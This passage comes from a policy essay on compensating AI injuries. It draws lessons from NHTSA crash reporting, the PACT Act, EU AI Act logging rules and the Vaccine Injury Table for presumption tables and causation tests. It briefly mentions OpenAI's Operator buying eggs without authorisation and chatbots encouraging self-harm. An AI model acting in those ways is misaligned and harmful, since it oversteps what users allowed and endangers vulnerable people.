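In the first ten months, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. By July 2024 the data for both technologies contained 2,703 records, as *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (2025) reports, although one crash can produce several records. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an analysis by a member of NHTSA's staff, counted 1,493 separate crashes with an automated driving system on during the window. The agency now expects 9,574 reports a year:

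| Type of report | Expected each year |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance, within five days | 3,704 |
| Automated driving, within five days | 2,810 |
| Automated driving, monthly | 2,615 |
| Updates to earlier reports | 445 |

NHTSA first described the figure for driver assistance as a high-end estimate, but has kept it after receiving more data.

These numbers do not show that automation is becoming more dangerous, because more cases will pass the involvement test as the technology spreads, even if AI causes no additional harm. Suppose drivers use assistance for 30 per cent of their mileage and it has no effect on crash risk. About 30 per cent of crashes would still happen with it on, and all the serious ones among them would pass the test.

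Readers also cannot tell from the reports which company's technology is safest, because companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a system with more miles has more opportunities to crash, so raw counts reflect both how it behaves and how much it is used. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that it did not design for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

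Uneven record-keeping is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the rule. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's public page on the data, warns that many driver-assistance systems record little about whether they were on. Most of these cars belong to private owners, so the manufacturer may never hear of a crash, or may hear of it from an owner who does not mention the automation. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data will therefore report more crashes than one whose cars do not, even if their systems are equally safe. Teslas, which send such data to the company, accounted for 273 of the first 392 driver-assistance crashes reported. The count alone does not show how much of that share is due to better records, heavier use or worse performance.

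The agency adds that first reports may be incomplete and that companies need not verify them. Some companies have also confused the two kinds of technology. A company must pass on new information it receives but need not look for more. Even when companies file complete reports on time, an involvement test can miss cases because nobody kept the evidence.

The public sees less than NHTSA does because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential, including the crash narrative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described three deaths in crashes where the filings listed Tesla's automation as engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. A reader who knows only that the automation was on cannot tell whether a crash resembled the barrier example or the Atlanta one.

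An investigation can uncover information missing from a report. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA began investigating the self-driving company Avride in May 2026 after identifying 16 crashes. The number of crashes justified a closer look, though no one had yet identified a fault. By August, Avride had recalled 223 vehicles because its software might change lanes without yielding or keeping a safe distance.

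The duty to report will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces the current order. While the previous version was in force, NHTSA announced plans to propose a permanent rule that might also require reporting of fleet sizes and mileage, according to the law firm Honigman. The agency was still planning that rule in May 2026.

### Presuming exposure from place and date

A crash report depends on someone having a record of the automation. Where exposure records are missing, a programme can infer exposure from other facts, as the PACT Act of 2022, an American law on veterans' toxic exposures, does. The US military burned waste in open pits in Iraq and Afghanistan, and few veterans could later prove what smoke they had breathed or when. The Act lets the Department of Veterans Affairs rely on service records instead. Veterans are presumed to have been exposed to a list of airborne hazards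 if they served in Iraq, Kuwait or certain other countries in the region from 2 August 1990, or in Afghanistan and several more countries from 11 September 2001. The department can rebut this presumption only with positive evidence that the veteran was not exposed. A further presumption connects the exposure to listed diseases.

The Act also deals with gaps in individual veterans' records. When a veteran claims a toxic exposure, the department must check the government's exposure-tracking records. If the exposure isn't recorded there, the department must still consider the claim in light of the overall circumstances of the veteran's service.

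Approval rates rose sharply. An official told Congress in 2020 that the department had granted about 2,800 of 12,600 burn-pit claims, or 22 per cent, between 2007 and mid-2020. By May 2024 it had granted more than a million claims related to the PACT Act and was approving roughly three in four of those it decided. The two rates are only loosely comparable, because the later figures include other exposures, such as herbicides in the Vietnam era, and because the Act relaxed the proof of causation as well as the proof of exposure. The approval rate also does not show how many false awards the department made, since it no longer had to establish the true cause in each case.

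A fund for AI injuries could use the same approach for the woman with the missed tumour. She may have no way to obtain the software's log, but she knows where and when she had her mammogram. If the hospital had to register the dates on which it used the software, an official could presume that the software had rated her scan. The fairness of this presumption depends on how widely the hospital used the software. If the software rated 95 of every 100 scans, the presumption would be wrong for five of them. If only two of ten radiologists used it, and all ten read the same number of scans, the presumption would be wrong for 80 of every 100. The fund should therefore require a minimum rate of use before applying the presumption, and let the hospital rebut it by showing that a particular scan bypassed the software.

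The method works for systems that an organisation applies to nearly everyone, such as screening software or a bank's credit score. It is of little use for chatbots, because a person's location and the date give almost no evidence of whether they asked one for advice. A programme needs logs to establish that a chatbot was involved.

### What the AI Act requires firms to record

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor how the system performs in use. The Act specifies minimum contents for only one group, remote biometric identification systems, such as software that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match,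 and who verified the result. Firms that make or use other high-risk systems must work out for themselves what a sufficient log contains.

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. These duties follow the same delayed timetable as the reporting duty, so the earliest will apply from December 2027. They will not cover most general-purpose chatbots and shopping agents, because the Act does not class them as high-risk.

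A six-month minimum is too short for many injuries. The woman discovered her tumour after 20 months, by which time a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted the log. Medical-records law may require the hospital to keep the scan and the radiologist's report for much longer, but not necessarily the software's rating. A compensation programme should make firms keep logs at least until the deadline for filing a claim.

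What a log contains matters as much as how long it is kept. A log that shows only that a system was running satisfies the involvement test but is little help to an official assessing causation. The table lists suggested log contents for three kinds of system.

| System | To show involvement | To help with causation later | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Account, time, model version and full exchange | The developer's hidden instructions, stored memories, documents the model used, and warnings it gave | Conversations are private, and users may delete them |
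| Clinical tool | Scan or patient identifier, time, software version and output | Sensitivity setting, when the clinician opened the output, and the clinician's opinion before and after | The hospital and the software company may each hold half the record |
| Agent | Identity of the agent, the account it used, and each action with its time | The user's instructions, approvals sought and given, and the response to each action | The victim may see the action without knowing which agent took it |

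For the mammogram, the most useful entry is again the radiologist's opinion from before they opened the software's rating. For the eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought without authorisation, the important entry would be the one showing whether the agent asked for approval before it paid.

Agents also need an identifier that other people's systems can record. After the July 2026 compromise of Hugging Face's infrastructure, OpenAI took days to learn that its models were responsible. Automatic log retention is safer than a duty that begins only when a firm suspects its agent was involved, because a firm that doesn't know of the involvement won't know to preserve the logs.

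Privacy is the main argument against keeping everything for years, especially for chatbots, since people tell them about their health and their marriages. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the full exchange for a short time and a minimal record for longer. That record could contain the time, the model version and a digital fingerprint of the text, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. Users who had saved a conversation could then prove it was genuine even after the firm had deleted its copy, but those who had saved nothing could not prove what was said.

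### When a missing log should count against a firm

A firm can benefit from keeping no logs, just as a carmaker with poor data reports fewer crashes. Courts have rules for lost evidence, but some would be too hard for claimants to meet in a claims programme. In American federal courts, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive its opponent of them. Few patients could prove that a hospital deleted a file with that intent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more generous to claimants, because a court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose. The company can rebut this presumption. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

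A compensation programme could hold a missing log against a firm if the firm either had a duty to keep it or already knew of the harm, and if the claimant has some other evidence that the system was in use. A hospital invoice that lists AI-assisted screening would be enough. Without the requirement for other evidence, anyone could claim that a chatbot had advised them and rely on the company's inability to prove otherwise. The programme should treat a firm that never created a required log no better than one that deleted it. If the retention period had lawfully expired, the programme should not hold the missing log against the firm and should rely on dates of use instead.

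When a log is missing, the official should presume only what it would have shown. Usually that is the software's involvement, so the woman would still have to show that its rating affected her diagnosis. If the hospital also had a duty to record the radiologist's first opinion and lost the record, the official could presume that the radiologist saw the software's rating before forming a view. The official should not presume the whole causal chain, because poor record-keeping would then lead to awards for AI injuries even when any radiologist would have missed the tumour.

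When the whole industry finances a fund, even a well-designed presumption may not improve record-keeping, because the firm that lost the log pays only a small part of the additional award. To change that firm's behaviour, the programme would have to charge it directly, for instance by recovering part of the award from it or raising its contribution the following year. The programme should charge whichever firm held the record, since a hospital cannot preserve a log that exists only on the software company's servers.

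## Writing a table of presumed injuries

An official who knows that an AI system was involved in a harm can use a presumption table to settle causation without an expert. How often the table gives the wrong answer depends on how its entries are drafted. The Vaccine Injury Table, which Congress enacted in 1986, is a well-documented example because the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has revised it several times, and auditors, courts and claimants have argued over the results.

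### One entry, part by part

A nurse who gives a flu jab badly can push the needle into the tissue around the shoulder joint and inflame it. The programme compensates this injury more often than any other, according to CBS News. Its entry in the current *Vaccine injury table* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulation, has five parts.

| Part | Flu vaccine and shoulder injury | Error it controls |
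|---|---|---|
| Product | A seasonal flu vaccine | Awards for exposures that nobody has studied |
| Injury | Shoulder injury from the injection | Awards for harms that injections do not cause |
| Onset window | Pain starts within 48 hours | Awards for pain that began later by coincidence |
| Definition | Pain and stiffness only in the injected shoulder, with no earlier trouble there that would explain them | Awards for old injuries and general joint disease |
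| Exclusions | No other condition that explains the symptoms, such as a nerve disorder | Awards for harms with a known different cause |

Every part of the table that prevents false awards can also produce false denials, and this trade-off is clearest in the time window. Suppose a disease strikes one person in a million each day for reasons unrelated to a vaccine. The vaccine causes 20 more cases per million doses, 18 within the first ten days and two in the next 30. For every million doses, a ten-day window covers 18 vaccine cases and 10 coincidental ones. Extending the window to 40 days adds the last two vaccine cases and 30 more coincidental ones, so two thirds of the awards would be false.

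Some windows also have a minimum. To qualify, Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that causes weakness and sometimes paralysis, must begin between 3 and 42 days after a flu vaccine. The immune reaction that could cause it takes time, so an illness that starts on the first day probably has another cause. Such a minimum prevents false awards while adding almost no false denials.

The wording of an exclusion determines who loses when the evidence is unclear. A claimant with the shoulder injury must show, among other things, that nothing else explains it. For encephalopathy, a serious disturbance of brain function, the exclusion applies only "if it is shown" that something else was responsible. The table also counts a condition of unknown cause if it meets the definition, so the government cannot defeat a claim by pointing out that doctors often fail to explain such illnesses.

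A few entries use a laboratory test instead of a time window. If a patient with a weakened immune system develops measles and the test identifies the vaccine strain, the illness qualifies however late it appears. If the test finds a wild strain, the claim falls outside the table. The 12-month limit applies only when nobody tested the virus or the result was inconclusive. For an AI system, a good log could similarly replace the time window, which would then apply only when the log is missing.

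### The French tables and their second route

A vaccination is a single event with a date, but many harmful exposures build up over months. France has compensated occupational diseases through tables since 1919, and these tables deal with gradual exposure by adding conditions about the work. Table 57 of the French social security code covers, among other things, tears of the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder. An MRI scan must normally confirm the tear. The work must have involved holding an unsupported arm at 60 degrees or more from the body for at least two hours a day, or at 90 degrees or more for at least one hour a day, and must have lasted at least a year. A doctor must also have first recorded the tear within a year after the work stopped.

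The list of tasks corresponds to the product in the vaccine table, and the time limit corresponds to the onset window. The minimum exposure period has no equivalent in the American vaccine programme. It excludes people who did the work for only a few weeks and probably hurt their shoulders some other way. A misread scan is a single event, like a vaccination, while a year of daily conversations with a chatbot is closer to the repeated exposure of a job.

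France also differs in how it treats claims that fall outside a table. An American whose shoulder pain begins 50 hours after the injection loses the presumption and has to prove causation. Since 1993, a French worker who has a listed disease but misses a condition, such as the time limit, has been able to go to a regional committee of doctors. The committee must find that the person's usual work directly caused the disease, though the work need not be the only cause. If the disease appears in no table, the work must have "essentially and directly" caused it, and the disease must have killed the worker or left a permanent incapacity of at least 25 per cent. The insurance fund must follow the committee's opinion.

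This arrangement softens the effect of a somewhat arbitrary cut-off. The woman whose tumour was found after 20 months would miss an 18-month window by two months, and a French-style committee could focus on whether those two months made any difference. But the arrangement also brings judgement back into cases that the table was meant to make routine, and committees in different regions may decide similar cases differently. For AI injuries, I expect the near-miss route to be worth these drawbacks at first, because the drafters will have little evidence for choosing one cut-off over another.

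### Choosing what goes in the table

HHS can change the vaccine table by regulation. According to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), an overview by the health-policy research group KFF, HHS must give an outside advisory commission at least 90 days to review a change and then take public comments for 180 days. It must also hold a public hearing.

The commission has nine voting members: three health professionals, three members of the public and three lawyers (Rizek, 2025, *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*). At least two of the public members must represent injured children, and the lawyers must include one who acts for claimants and one who acts for manufacturers. The commission only advises HHS, which makes the decision.

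HHS has relied mainly on the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, for the science. The institute's first review, in 1991, took 11 experts 20 months and covered about 1,400 publications. The advisory commission has its own ranking of evidence, from 2006, which puts laboratory findings and controlled trials near the top and voluntary reports from doctors or patients near the bottom, just above individual case reports. Most public collections of AI incidents would also rank near the bottom.

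Evidence reviews are usually inconclusive. According to HHS (2017), the Institute of Medicine's 2012 report found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a causal link for 135 of the 158 vaccine-injury pairs that HHS staff later examined. Most of a table's contents therefore depend on the rule for inconclusive evidence.

Congress and HHS treated incomplete evidence in opposite ways. In 1986 Congress listed injuries on incomplete evidence, knowing that some awards would go to injuries vaccines had not caused, and expected later research to correct the list. HHS reasoned in its *National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Revision of the Vaccine Injury Table* (1995) that if the evidence was insufficient, it could not "reasonably determine" that a vaccine caused the injury, so it should remove the entry. Parents sued, arguing that HHS needed definitive evidence against a causal link before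 removing an entry. In *O'Connell v. Shalala* (1996), Judge Selya rejected the argument because the statute contained no such requirement.

Some parents and lawyers had also objected that the Institute looked for 95 per cent statistical confidence, while the programme decides individual claims on whether causation is more likely than not. HHS replied that scientists' usual standard was appropriate for writing the table and the lower one for deciding individual cases. The objection has some force, since a rare injury can fail a 95 per cent test merely because the studies were small. But relaxing the test would not have shown what proportion of the children who fell ill within the window did so because of the vaccine, and that proportion determines the number of false awards.

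HHS did consider the proportion of awards that would go to unrelated cases, though not openly. It declined to list Guillain-Barré syndrome for tetanus vaccine partly because it might have to pay for a great many unrelated cases to reach one very rare case that the vaccine had caused. GAO's *Vaccine Injury Compensation* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, found that HHS had never defined how many unrelated awards would be too many. HHS had removed seizure disorders because the evidence was inadequate, yet it kept a more narrowly defined encephalopathy for measles and mumps vaccines on equally inadequate evidence. The agency writing an AI table could avoid this criticism by publishing, for each entry, the estimated share of awards that would go to harms AI did not cause.

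Drafters cannot get that estimate from a fund's own awards. Two commenters on the 1995 rule wanted HHS to treat past awards as proof that the table was accurate. HHS refused because most of those claimants had won through the presumption.

### Narrowing the table in 1995

The original table presumed that a vaccine containing a pertussis (whooping cough) component had caused any encephalopathy or lasting seizure disorder that began within three days of vaccination. It also listed shock-collapse, in which a child goes limp and pale. Neurological disorders often appear in the first year of life, when babies get most of their vaccines, so it was common for one to begin soon after a vaccination by coincidence.

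In 1991 the Institute of Medicine found evidence consistent with the vaccine causing acute encephalopathy, but not enough to link it to lasting damage. An HHS task force wanted to remove all three entries. The advisory commission voted unanimously to keep encephalopathy with a clearer definition, and HHS agreed. After a ten-year British follow-up study appeared, the Institute concluded in 1994 that the balance of evidence was consistent with lasting damage in children who had a serious neurological illness within seven days of vaccination.

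The final rule removed seizure disorder and shock-collapse. It kept encephalopathy, but only for illnesses severe enough to require hospital care and with effects lasting at least six months. HHS also kept the three-day window, although the Institute's finding covered seven days. The claim of a child who fell seriously ill on the fifth day therefore remained off-table, despite some evidence supporting it.

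According to GAO, by February 1999, 611 of the programme's 1,368 awards, worth about half of the $974 million paid, had gone to people with injuries that HHS removed from the table in 1995 or 1997. The two revisions removed three injuries and added seven, but the additions accounted for only nine awards. The share of claimants alleging a listed injury fell from 74 to 55 per cent. This mattered because 35 per cent of claims for listed injuries had succeeded, compared with 13 per cent of claims for unlisted ones. The figures describe past awards and do not show how many later claimants lost because of the change.

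Later research mostly supports the narrowing. Doctors have since identified Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy caused by a genetic mutation. *Pertussis (Whooping Cough)*, a medical review, explains that fever after the old vaccine probably revealed the syndrome in affected children rather than causing their encephalopathy. On that account, many of the early awards were probably for injuries the vaccine did not cause. If the fever brought on a child's first seizure sooner, though, the earlier onset might still be a harm. The woman's tumour is a similar case, because it would have existed anyway but at a smaller size.

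### Adding the shoulder entry, and trying to remove it

HHS proposed the shoulder entry in 2015 and added it to the table in March 2017, along with fainting soon after an injection. KFF reports that petitions averaged 466 a year in fiscal years 2005–2014 and 1,238 a year in 2015–2025, and suggests that the wider table may be part of the reason. The entry itself looks less important in the annual figures that Rizek presented, because most of the growth came before it took effect. The programme received 1,120 petitions in fiscal 2016 and 1,238 in fiscal 2018, the first full year with the entry in force. News of the proposal may still have encouraged some people to file before the change.

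The programme compensated 28 per cent of the petitions it decided from 2006 to 2015, and 77 per cent in the following decade. The first figure is unusually low because the programme dismissed a large backlog of autism claims in 2011 and 2012. Average awards have stayed below $500,000 since 2015, which KFF attributes to milder injuries such as these. Small claims can still cause delay when there are many of them, and by 2020 the volume of shoulder claims was creating a backlog, according to Avalere Health's *Opportunities to Modernize the Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

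In July 2020 HHS proposed removing the shoulder and fainting entries. It argued that poor injection technique caused such injuries and that the programme existed for harms from vaccines themselves. Milmoe (2020), in *Open Letter to Secretary From Former VICP Attorney*, called the plan a "180-degree reversal" of a policy that officials had debated exhaustively three years earlier. Milmoe had an interest in the outcome as a claimants' lawyer at a firm whose founder had suffered a severe shoulder injury. HHS published the final removal rule on 21 January 2021, the day after President Biden took office. According to JD Supra, the new administration postponed the rule, proposed in March to rescind it and did so in April, so the removal never took effect.

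The dispute was more about how to define the cause than about medical evidence, since both sides accepted that injections can injure shoulders. The same issue would arise if a hospital installed sound AI software with the wrong settings. An AI table should specify whether it covers harm from how people install and use a system.

Petitions reached 2,057 in fiscal 2021, the year of the attempted removal, and fell to 1,029 the next year. Claimants may have hurried to file while the entry still existed, because the filing date determines which version of the table applies. The programme saw a much larger rush in 1990, when 3,263 people filed as a deadline for older injuries approached.

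### Pressure to expand the table in 2025 and 2026

HHS Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued that the programme should cover more conditions, including autism. KFF reports that advocates linked to Kennedy have called for as many as 300 additions to the table. It also notes that no credible evidence connects vaccines with autism, and the programme reached the same conclusion in a special proceeding in the 2000s.

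Listing a common condition without evidence would mostly produce false awards. About one in 31 American eight-year-olds has an autism diagnosis, which implies roughly 116,000 children from each year's births. The programme's trust fund held $4.66 billion in September 2025. If all the children from a single year qualified, paying them about $40,000 each would empty the fund.

None of this had changed the table by 10 August 2026. The regulation had last been amended in December 2021. In October 2026 HHS announced a research clinic, an updated monitoring system and payments to doctors who report suspected side effects (Alvarado, 2026, *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting*). Paying for reports will probably produce more of them whether or not vaccines are causing more injuries. A rise in reports would therefore be weak grounds for a new entry, and the commission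 also ranks such data as weak.

The required consultation slows an unsupported change but cannot block it, because HHS may overrule the commission. *O'Connell* may not offer much protection either, because a court that let HHS remove entries on inconclusive evidence might also let it add some, provided the decision was not arbitrary. Legislators who want stronger protection could require a favourable finding from an independent scientific body before any addition. That would reduce false awards but leave victims of new and poorly studied harms without a presumption for longer.

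### An illustrative AI table

The four entries below are an invented illustration of how drafters might apply these lessons. No programme uses them.

| Entry | Exposure | Presumed injury and window | Main conditions and exclusions | Could current evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated-driving crash | Automated driving system on within 30 seconds before impact | Physical injury recorded within 72 hours | The automated car hit something or braked without good reason. Excludes a lawfully stopped car that another vehicle hit | Yes, provisionally |
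| Clinical misreading | Software version with a confirmed fault rated the scan clear | Cancer diagnosed within 18 months of the scan | Independent readers find the tumour on the original scan. Excludes cases where the radiologist had already recorded a negative reading | Only for versions with a confirmed fault |
| Unauthorised agent transaction | Log shows that an AI agent made the payment | Financial loss reported within 60 days of the statement | Excludes payments that the user approved and payments by someone using a stolen login | Yes, where logs exist |
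| Chatbot-related self-harm | Conversation about self-harm with a chatbot | Suicide or attempted suicide within seven days | Chatbot encouraged the act | No |

The driving entry covers collisions in which an automated driving system was doing all the driving. A presumption is reasonable there because no one else was driving the car. The entry leaves out driver assistance, where a human shares control and the records are poor. The presumption would still produce some false awards, for example when a pedestrian steps out too late for anyone to stop. Crash reports do not show how often a competent human would have avoided the collision, so the programme should let the company rebut the presumption with sensor data, and should review the entry once it has decided enough cases.

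There is good evidence of general causation for misread scans. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced group assessed about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the rating was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82 to 46 per cent. But wrong ratings may be rare in practice, and a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women found more cancers with AI-supported screening than with standard reading. A presumption covering all AI-assisted screening would therefore pay for many tumours that radiologists would have missed without AI. Limiting the entry to software versions with a confirmed fault makes it more accurate, but excludes patients whose software had an undiscovered fault.

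The transaction entry needs no statistics about general causation, because the cause in each case can be identified from the log, as it can from the strain test for measles. The eggs that OpenAI's Operator bought would qualify. The exclusion for approved payments is harder to apply. A user who told an agent to "buy what we need for dinner" might have approved the eggs, so the programme would have to decide how specific an instruction must be to count as approval.

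Self-harm is the entry most likely to be added under political pressure and the hardest to justify with evidence. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people a week out of about 800 million. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, so a death soon after a conversation is weak evidence that the conversation caused it. If those 800 million users died by suicide at roughly the world average of 9 per 100,000 a year, about 1,400 would die each week even if chatbots had no effect.

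Requiring that the chatbot encouraged the act would exclude most coincidental cases, but nobody yet knows how much such encouragement raises the risk. These claims are better decided one at a time, because transcripts can be strong evidence in an individual case. Families have relied on them in lawsuits such as *Raine v. OpenAI*. The American tables for emergency vaccines and drugs offer a way to record this position. Where the evidence does not justify a presumption, the entry in the eCFR is "No condition covered", and claimants may still try to prove that the product injured them.

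### Keeping entries current when models change

Changing the vaccine table takes at least nine months for the consultation periods alone. The seizure entries stayed on the table for three and a half years after the Institute's first report. An AI company may replace a model several times in that period, so an entry for a particular version will often take effect after that version has been replaced. The entry would still help people whom that version had already injured, but not people using its successor.

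Drafters could instead define an entry by function, such as "software that screens mammograms". The vaccine table has good and bad examples of this. Its last item automatically extends the shoulder and fainting entries to any new vaccine that meets certain conditions, before anyone has studied that vaccine's own injuries. This is sensible because the injection itself causes both injuries, regardless of the vaccine. The pertussis entry is less convincing because it covers both the old whole-cell vaccine and the newer acellular one, even though *Prevention of Pertussis, Tetanus, and Diphtheria with Vaccines in the United States* reports that the evidence is inadequate to accept or reject a link between the acellular vaccine and encephalopathy.

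In the mammogram example, suppose an update cuts the faulty version's misses from 150 per 1,000 to 75, compared with 60 for a working version. Only 15 of the 75 would be due to the remaining fault, so the probability of causation would fall from 60 per cent to 20. An entry that still covered all mammogram software would then lead to four false awards for every correct one. Payments by agents are different, because the harm comes from giving software the power to spend money, and the log shows what caused it whichever model is running. The table should therefore name versions in the clinical entry, but it can define the transaction entry by function.

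An expiry date would force officials to review outdated entries. If the original vaccine entries had lapsed five years after the programme opened in October 1988, the seizure entry would have ended in 1993 instead of 1995. But the same rule would have ended the shoulder entry in 2022 unless officials renewed it, so an administration that disliked the entry could have removed it by doing nothing, without a hearing or public comment. If expiry depends on the filing date, it also encourages a rush of claims before the deadline.

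Both problems are smaller if expiry depends on the date of exposure. A patient scanned while the entry was in force would keep the presumption however late she filed, and only patients scanned later would lose it. For functions that change quickly, the programme could extend an entry to each new version for 12 months. The provider could end the extension early by passing an independent test on the fault that justified the entry. The test would have to use scans the provider had not seen, since the provider could otherwise tune the software to pass it.

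## Deciding claims that the table does not cover

The table may not cover a claim because it doesn't list the injury or the software version, or because the harm came to light too late, as in the mammogram example. An official then has to decide whether the AI caused the harm in that case. People making such claims about vaccines have to argue from medical records and expert opinion. The American programme for nuclear workers uses radiation doses and cancer statistics to calculate the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer. Drug-safety reviewers work through standard questions, sometimes giving points for each answer.

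### The three-part test for vaccine claims

In March 1997 Margaret Althen, aged 49, had a tetanus vaccination. Eighteen days later she saw a doctor about a constant headache and blurred vision, and within four days she had lost the sight in her right eye. Her doctors eventually diagnosed an inflammatory disease of the brain and nerves. She had no published study linking the disease to the vaccine, but a neurologist testified that the vaccine had caused it and that the interval was medically plausible.

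A special master, one of the court officers who decide vaccine claims, found the theory plausible but rejected the claim because she had no peer-reviewed research. A judge reversed that decision, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, agreed with the judge in *Althen v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2005). An off-table claimant must show that three things are more likely than not:

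1. A medical theory connects the vaccine with the injury.
2. A logical sequence of cause and effect shows that the vaccination was the reason for the injury.
3. The injury followed the vaccination within a suitable time.

The theory concerns general causation, and the logical sequence concerns the individual case. Neither good timing nor ruling out other causes is enough on its own. But the claimant can rely on an expert's opinion and does not need published research or a known biological mechanism. The court reasoned that Congress wanted "close calls regarding causation" decided in claimants' favor, in a field where direct proof is rare. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that something else caused the injury.

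In the mammogram case, the theory would be that a wrong rating can lead a radiologist to overlook a visible tumour, and experiments already support this. For the logical sequence, the woman would need evidence about her own scan, such as a log showing that the radiologist opened the rating before deciding. Timing is less informative than it is for vaccines, because a missed tumour may come to light at any point over several years, and the delay before diagnosis is weak evidence of why the radiologist missed it. Whether the software's rating came before the radiologist's decision matters more, and the two may be seconds apart.

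The Federal Circuit has sometimes used the test to overturn refusals of compensation. In *Capizzano v. Sec'y of Health & Human Servs*, it set aside the rejection of a claim that a hepatitis B vaccine had caused rheumatoid arthritis. According to FindLaw's *Andreu v. Sec'y. of Health & Human Servs., No. 2008-5184* (2009), it reversed another refusal because the special master had demanded conclusive proof from the medical literature. But claimants also lose under the test. In *White v. HHS* (2025), the court upheld findings against a claimant who had argued that the evidence was evenly balanced and that this was enough to win.

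*The Plague of Causation in the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act* (Grey, 2011) argues that the courts have relaxed the proof required further than the statute allows. A vaccine claimant may win with an expert's educated guess, which a judge would often reject in an ordinary lawsuit over a toxic substance. Grey adds that courts frequently merge general and individual causation, and that they have been inconsistent about how much evidence is enough and who must rule out other causes.

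Grey nevertheless wants Congress to loosen the statute by replacing causation with "association". A claimant would have to show that the vaccine could in theory cause the injury, that researchers had not ruled out a link, that the timing fitted, and that the claimant had no earlier history of the disease. The government would then have to prove that another cause was more likely. This would make the burden of proof clearer, but would be a poor model for AI. Researchers have tested few AI products for most of the harms that people might attribute to them, so they have ruled out very little, and almost any claim with a plausible story and the right timing would pass.

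A separate American programme, for emergency products such as COVID-19 vaccines, uses a much stricter standard of "compelling, reliable, valid" medical and scientific evidence. By June 2026 it had found 149 of 8,004 decided claims eligible, or about 2 per cent, according to *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) from HRSA, the HHS agency that administers both programmes. The programme also refuses claims that arrive late or lack medical records, so the standard alone does not explain the low rate.

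Reasoned proof is slow even under the looser test. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) reports more than 3,400 pending petitions and a legal limit of eight special masters, or over 400 petitions each. The claimant in *Townsend v. HHS* (2026), who blamed a flu vaccine for multiple sclerosis, filed in April 2014, and the Federal Circuit issued its opinion in March 2026.

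### How vaccine claims end

In 1999, 28 per cent of vaccine claims were off-table. GAO reported in 2014 that the figure for new claims since 2009 was more than 98 per cent, partly because HHS had added vaccines to the programme without listing any injuries for them. The share is probably much lower now, because the 2017 revision of the table added Guillain-Barré syndrome after flu vaccination as well as shoulder injuries (Federal Register, 2017). HRSA's monthly statistics do not separate on-table from off-table claims, so they do not show whether the share has fallen.

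They do show how claims end. HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026) gives the outcomes of 14,970 petitions filed between 2006 and 2024:

| Outcome | Petitions | Share | Did anyone find that the vaccine caused the injury? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS conceded | 4,010 | 27% | Yes, from the evidence or the table's presumption |
| Special master or judge awarded compensation | 534 | 4% | Yes, from the evidence or the table's presumption |
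| The parties settled | 6,506 | 43% | No |
| Dismissed | 3,920 | 26% | No, but some claims failed for other reasons |

In a settlement, HHS agrees to pay without accepting that the vaccine caused the injury, and the court does not decide whether it did. The parties may settle to save time and expense or to avoid the risk of losing. HHS could sensibly settle a claim it expected to win if the payment was small enough. The settled claims therefore include an unknown number of injuries that vaccines did not cause.

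Dismissals are also hard to interpret, because they include late and withdrawn petitions. Three quarters of the decided claims over HPV vaccines ended in dismissal, compared with 14 per cent of those over flu vaccines. Weaker medical evidence may be one reason, but some HPV claimants filed only because they had to do so before suing the manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) describes an attorney who had started and then withdrawn about 320 cases.

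Concessions have become more common. In 2014 GAO found that HHS had conceded about 10 per cent of the compensated claims filed since 2006 and settled about 80 per cent. Between June 2024 and November 2025, HHS conceded 592 of the 1,452 compensated claims (41 per cent) and settled 691 without conceding (48 per cent), according to the Department of Justice (2025). The 2017 additions to the table probably contributed to the increase, since HHS can concede a claim that meets an entry without investigating what caused the injury. Settlements still took a median of 777 days.

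If an AI fund settled most of its claims, its award totals would not show how many injuries AI had caused. For each settled case, officials could estimate the probability that AI caused the injury and record it separately from the payment. Researchers could then use these estimates, with caution, to look for patterns.

### Calculating the probability of causation

If researchers have measured how much an exposure raises the risk of a harm, officials can calculate the probability of causation. They need the relative risk, or RR, which is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. Suppose that *b* people in every 1,000 suffer the harm without the exposure. With it, RR × *b* people suffer the harm, and *b* of them would have suffered it anyway. The other (RR − 1) × *b* are excess cases. Dividing the excess cases by all the cases gives the formula:

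Probability of causation = (RR − 1) × *b* / (RR × *b*) = (RR − 1) / RR

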